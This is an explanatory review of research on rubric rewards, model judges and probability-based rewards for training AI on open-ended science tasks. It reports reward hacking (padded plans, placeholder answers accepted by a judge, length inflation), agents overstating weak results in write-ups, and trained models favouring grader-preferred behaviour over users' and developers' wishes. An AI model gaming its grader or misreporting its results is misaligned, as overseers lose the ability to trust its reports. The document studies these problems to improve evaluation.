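In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough test of rubric rewards on open-ended research. They trained models to write research plans, drawing both the problems and the rubrics from published papers.

1. A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, read each paper and picked out up to three insights. For each one, it described the situation the researchers had faced before they had the insight, including their goals and constraints.
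2. With the whole paper available, it wrote 15 rubric items and a reference solution for each goal.
3. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, cut the list to ten items and kept the best of the three goals.

This produced 6,872 training goals in machine learning and similar collections from medicine and from recent preprints in eight subjects. One goal was to design an automatic way to improve the documentation language models use to call software tools. About half of its rubric items repeat requirements in the goal, such as working without human intervention. The rest describe features the goal doesn't mention, such as deciding when to stop editing by comparing successive versions of the documentation. A plan that solved the problem in a different way could lose points on those items, just as a workable synthesis loses points if it differs from the one in the patent.

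During training, the grader was a frozen copy of the initial model, Qwen3-30B. It received the rubric and the reference solution, while the policy received only the goal. For each rubric item, the grader checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific, justifying its choices and avoiding unnecessary cost, and listed any that the plan violated. An item counted only if the list was empty. The reward was the share of items that counted, minus 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words or lacked the required format. Without a length limit, plans grew much longer, because a longer plan is likely to touch on more items.

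Using a frozen copy of the model as the judge produced no improvement in the earlier checklist experiments but did here, perhaps because the judge had information from the paper that the policy lacked.

Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each comparison, or 225 hours in total.

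| Question | Share of judgments that favoured the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps? | 36.4% |

The average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. This is good evidence that the training improved the plans in experts' judgment, although nobody carried them out.

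It is weaker evidence that experts can tell which of two particular plans is better. All three experts agreed on only 33 of the 100 goals, and favoured the trained model on 31 of those. If each expert had independently had a 70% chance of favouring the trained model on every goal, all three would have agreed on about 37. Tied ratings may have lowered the actual number, but the results don't show strong agreement about individual plans. A jury of three leading models also agreed only weakly with the experts' majority view (Cohen's kappa was 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

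The experts rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan. That suggests most of the items belong in the rubric, but it doesn't show that the rubric is complete. A plan can meet ten necessary requirements and still have a fatal flaw that no item covers.

### Signs of overfitting to the grader

Goel and colleagues checked for reward hacking by having Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model than the training grader, grade plans from different stages of training. The training grader's scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps Claude Sonnet 4's scores no longer rose with them. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the training grader may have wrongly rewarded. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100 for their main results.

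The two graders disagreed most clearly about cost and effort. The training grader rated the plans as increasingly economical, while Claude rated them as less and less so. The experts' low feasibility ratings support Claude's assessment, so stopping at step 100 did not remove this problem.

In a smaller experiment with Claude as the judge, a 4-billion-parameter model's plans satisfied 12.0% of rubric items before training and 29.7% after training with the full reward. The score was 20.9% when the reward left out the rubrics for individual goals and 19.8% when it left out the general guidelines. Supervised training on the reference solutions lowered the score to 3.4%, because the model copied their style and began to ignore explicit requirements. The reference solutions themselves scored 24.1%, but they were vague summaries by Llama, so the trained model's higher score doesn't mean that its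 plans were better than the published research.

### Can rubric points make up for a wrong answer?

Many open-ended science questions have a short reference answer as well as a rubric. Chen and colleagues, who sorted about a million science questions by whether a fixed procedure could check them, used both. OpenAI's o3 wrote rubrics for the 545,000 questions that needed judgment, with an average of 14.5 items each. Their training method, Dr. SCI, uses a 4-billion-parameter model to judge every rubric item and, separately, to compare the final answer with the reference:

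reward = (4 × answer correct + sum of the weights of items met) / (4 + sum of all item weights)

"Answer correct" is 1 or 0. Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important items 0.7, optional items 0.3 and listed mistakes 0.9. All the weights are positive, so avoiding a mistake has to count as meeting an item.

Chen and colleagues state that scoring the answer separately prevents met rubric items from compensating for a wrong answer. Their example question, about the traits of archosaurs (the group that includes birds and crocodiles), contradicts this. Its rubric has four essential items, four important ones, two optional ones and four mistakes, with a total weight of 4 + 2.8 + 0.6 + 3.6 = 11, so the denominator is 15.

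| Response | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer, every item met | 11 / 15 | 0.73 |
| Right final answer, no explanation | (4 + 2.7) / 15 | 0.45 |
| Blank | 2.7 / 15 | 0.18 |

The last two responses get 2.7 points for avoiding three of the four listed mistakes. The fourth mistake is failing to compare archosaurs with other reptiles.

The example is not unusual. If a question has the average number of items (14.5) and of essential items (4.3), and every other item has the lowest possible weight (0.3), the item weights still add up to 7.4, compared with 4 for the answer. A response that met every item but gave the wrong answer would then score 0.65.

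A response that meets every rubric item will rarely have a wrong answer, because the essential items usually cover the same facts as the reference. When the rubric score and the answer check disagree, the answer check may be wrong. Chen and colleagues describe a verifier that rejected a correct definition of leiomyoma, a benign tumour of smooth muscle, because it didn't mention where these tumours usually occur. Rubric points reduce the effect of such errors.

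A developer could guarantee that no wrong answer outscores a right one by giving the answer as much weight as all the rubric items combined. Wrong answers would then score at most 0.5, and right ones at least 0.5. Chen and colleagues mention an optional gate with a similar aim, under which only correct answers would generally exceed 0.5, but it isn't part of their main formula.

They compared rewards by training copies of the same model, each with a different reward, on 100,000 open-ended questions. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and GPQA-General contains the same questions without the answer options.

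| Training reward | GPQA-Diamond | GPQA-General |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 16.3% |
| Model judge, right or wrong | 42.7% | 9.8% |
| Weighted average of rubric items | 48.7% | 18.7% |
| Rubric items and final answer (Dr. SCI) | 50.8% | 23.6% |

The all-or-nothing judge made the model worse. In an early run, the model learned to put a meaningless placeholder where its answer should have been. The judge filled in the missing answer, apparently by paraphrasing the reference answer, and marked it correct. Chen and colleagues changed the judge's instructions to reject placeholders, but it still accepted some wrong answers and rejected some correct ones.

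With the rubric average alone, responses grew to more than 8,192 tokens within 100 steps, as training pushed the model to collect points on many items. Chen and colleagues also blame the narrow spread of these rewards, whose standard deviation was 0.10, compared with 0.24 for Dr. SCI. This explanation is doubtful because GRPO divides by the spread within each group. More likely, the differences between scores reflected length and noise more than correctness.

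Adding the answer check clearly did better than the rubric average on GPQA-General, although the test used the same grading prompt as the answer check in training. The size of the improvement over the starting model is less certain, because what appears to be the same model scores 24.6% on GPQA-General elsewhere in the paper, not 16.3%. If the higher figure is right, Dr. SCI's reward produced no gain on that test when used only on open-ended questions.

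### Short answers and research questions

Rubrics are also used to test finished models, and the results suggest how much a benchmark with short answers can miss. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-part test. Former medallists and coaches from international science competitions wrote the Olympiad questions, which have a number, a formula or a short phrase as the answer. Scientists who have a doctorate or are working towards one wrote the Research questions, which are tasks that might come up in a research project and should take at least three to five hours. Each Research question has an expert rubric worth 10 points, and an answer needs at least 7 to count as a success. GPT-5 grades the answers.

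At the benchmark's launch, GPT-5.2 answered 77% of the Olympiad questions correctly but succeeded on only 25% of the Research questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on the Olympiad part, and GPT-5 tied with GPT-5.2 on the Research part. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores don't reflect what current models can do.

The Research questions are also longer and more specialized, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the grading method. The threshold for success also affects the gap. A model that earned 6 points on every question would have a success rate of 0%, while one that earned 7 on half of them and 0 on the rest would have a success rate of 50% despite a lower average.

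A solution can also pass with a serious error. One Research question concerns waves in a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Its rubric gives most of its points for particular equations and 1.5 points for the condition under which the waves become unstable. A solution could get that condition wrong and still score 8.5, even though it would fail a researcher who needed to know whether the plasma was stable.

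Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these rubrics are less objective than comparing two numbers and depend on the judge's abilities. They also discarded or changed questions that OpenAI's internal models did well on, which makes the test harder for those models in particular.

### Using the probability of a reference answer

When a question has a reference answer, a developer can compute the reward from the policy's own probabilities instead of using rubrics or a separate judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) proposes one such reward, CER, which measures how likely the policy is to reach the reference answer from the kind of reasoning that leads to the answer it gave.

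Suppose the reference answer is 14, and the model has written two solutions, each without its final line. The table shows how probable each final answer is after each solution.

| | 14 | 13 | 94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After solution A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| After solution B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| CER | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

To score the answer 13, CER averages the probabilities of 14 after the two solutions (0.8 and 0.1), weighting each by how likely that solution is to lead to 13 (0.2 and 0.1). The result is (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.57. The answer 13 scores well because it usually follows solution A, which usually leads to 14.

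Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern in training. On a counting question whose answer was 14, the scores were 0.752 for 14, 0.313 for 13 and 0.00004 for 94. They attribute the score for 13 to its closeness to 14, but the formula doesn't measure numerical distance. An answer of 15 would score close to 0 if the reasoning behind it almost never led to 14.

They also prove that the expected CER of the model's answers equals its probability of giving exactly the reference answer, which is 0.45 in the example. The average reward therefore still has a clear meaning, which most kinds of partial credit lack.

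CER's main advantage is that it can credit answers worded differently from the reference. When the reference answer to "Is quantum physics deterministic?" was "No", the model gave 16 answers in ten wordings. CER gave credit to all 16, while an exact comparison would accept only "No".

The same tolerance can blur the scientific distinction between association and causation. Reasoning that leads to "the drug is associated with faster recovery" may often lead to "the drug speeds recovery" as well, so CER would give the two claims similar scores. CER also gives the same reward to every attempt with the same final answer, so the argument from the study without a control group would score as high as one from a careful trial.

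Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained with CER on 50,000 questions from subjects other than mathematics, averaged 48.7% and 52.3% on six benchmarks. The best alternative, a separate verifier model, gave 47.7% and 51.8%, and exact comparison gave 46.5% and 49.5%. CER's gains over the verifier are small. All six benchmarks use short answers or multiple-choice options, so they don't test whether CER improves scientific arguments.

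### Using a verifier's confidence

A separate verifier can also give partial credit if the reward is the probability it assigns to the verdict "correct". Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, training a 7-billion-parameter verifier on 160,000 judgments by a model ten times as large. The verifier is given the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response.

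That number measures the verifier's confidence, just as rbio1's rewards measure the confidence of a biological model. A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that the answer is 70% right. An incomplete answer might get that score, and so might a perfect one in unusual wording.

Su and colleagues compared these soft rewards with binary verdicts from the same verifier on college-level questions in 48 subjects, using three training methods.

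| Training method | Binary verdict | Soft reward |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| REINFORCE++ | 29.1% | 29.0% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 30.0% |

Soft rewards helped with two of the methods and made no difference with the third. On mathematics, where the verifier was probably more certain, they made almost no difference with any method. The larger model that supplied the verifier's training data also graded the test, so part of the improvement may come from learning to produce answers that model accepts.

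Two language models agreed closely when they compared answers with a reference, with a kappa above 0.88 on the college-level questions. The kappa of 0.30 for research plans measured agreement between models and people, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, matching an answer to a reference is plausibly much easier than judging a plan on its merits. But the verifier doesn't check the argument, so a response with invented evidence and a correct final answer can get full reward.

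### Agreement among several checks

Sci-CoE can work without a reference answer because it rewards the share of the model's own checks that an answer passes. He and colleagues report that when agreement among those checks was the only aim, the checks became very similar and often looked only at superficial features such as format. Almost every answer passes such a check, so the policy gets high rewards that don't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

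Sci-CoE therefore starts with about 4,000 questions that have known answers. It rewards a check for rejecting wrong answers and penalizes it for rejecting a right one. On unlabelled questions, it treats answers that pass at least 80% of the checks as right. A check gets a larger reward if it differs in meaning from the others, but also if it is close to their average meaning, which is meant to keep it relevant. However, rewarding closeness to the average could discourage an unusual check that would find the error.

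In one example, a model had to calculate how many stages, called theoretical plates, a distillation column needs. It answered six, but the correct number was seven. A broad check of the steps accepted the answer because the figures looked plausible, while a check that recalculated the column stage by stage rejected it. If there had been nine checks like the first and one like the second, the wrong answer would have earned 0.9. The argument about colds could also earn 0.9 if nine checks covered its arithmetic, units and citations and only one tested for a control group.

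He and colleagues give a formula for how much shared errors matter. If each of M checks is wrong with probability ε, and the correlation between any two checks' errors is ρ, the variance of their average is

ε(1 − ε) × (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M

A single check that is wrong 30% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.46. Averaging ten such checks reduces this to 0.14 if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 0.34 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

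The experiments support writing out the checks, but the gains are small. Qwen3-8B scored 61.6% on GPQA-Diamond before training and 64.1% after training with written checks. Training with a much larger model that judged the answers directly, without written checks, lowered the score to 58.1%. Rewarding agreement alone gave 63.1%, so the extra rewards for varied and typical checks added only about two correct answers out of 198. Like the CER results, these scores measure final answers, not the quality of the arguments.

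### Waiting for later outcomes

Another approach is to check a model's predictions against what later happens in the scientific community. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 30,000 questions about what would happen after a cutoff date. In one kind of question, the model sees four new papers from the same conference and year and predicts which will collect the most citations. In others, it predicts a paper's award level, a researcher's next topic or a benchmark score. The model works offline with information from before the cutoff.

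This is a benchmark, but a developer could use the same outcomes in training to reward either forecasts or the research itself. The outcomes are hard to manipulate in advance because they don't exist yet when the model writes its answer. But the delay is a serious drawback. Ye and colleagues counted citations in November 2025 and left out one of that year's conferences because its papers were too recent. Such results arrive too late for a training run that lasts days or weeks, so a developer would have to use older papers, whose outcomes may already be in the model's training data.

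Citations measure attention more than correctness. A bad argument with a striking conclusion can attract many citations, including from researchers who refute it, while a careful study in an unfashionable field may get few. The citation questions also include the authors' names, so a forecaster could do well by recognizing famous researchers without assessing their ideas. Awards reflect the judgment of experts at the time, including any shared blind spots. Ye and colleagues call the benchmark "semi-verifiable" because the outcomes can be observed but the quality of an idea can't.

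Even these outcomes are hard to predict. For awards made after the cutoff, the best of 11 models predicted the level correctly 33.6% of the time, and five models did worse than the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four levels. Successful replication would be a better outcome to reward than citations or awards, but it is slower and more expensive to obtain.

### Convincing reports of weak results

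Rubrics and model judges usually grade what a model writes about its work, so they can give high scores to bad research that is described well. Two studies from 2026 suggest that this is a danger in practice. In one, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but those researchers rejected both results.

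Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated these results in their write-ups. A judge with only the write-up and a rubric item such as "demonstrates a clear improvement" might have given full credit. An independent measurement could expose the overstatement in this case, so it should determine the reward, and a rubric should grade only what the measurement doesn't cover.

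Neither study trained models with rubric rewards, so neither shows that such rewards cause overstatement. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues studied how reinforcement learning changes a model's behaviour towards its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader preferred one kind of behaviour and its users or developers another. Later versions more often chose the behaviour the grader preferred.

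The experiment did not test partial credit, so it doesn't show whether a detailed rubric makes this tendency stronger or weaker than a binary reward does. Still, its result is a reason for developers to check a trained model with a grader that was not used in training. Goel and colleagues could use a stronger model for this, but they point out that no stronger model is available to grade the most capable ones, and conclude that human experts would have to check those.
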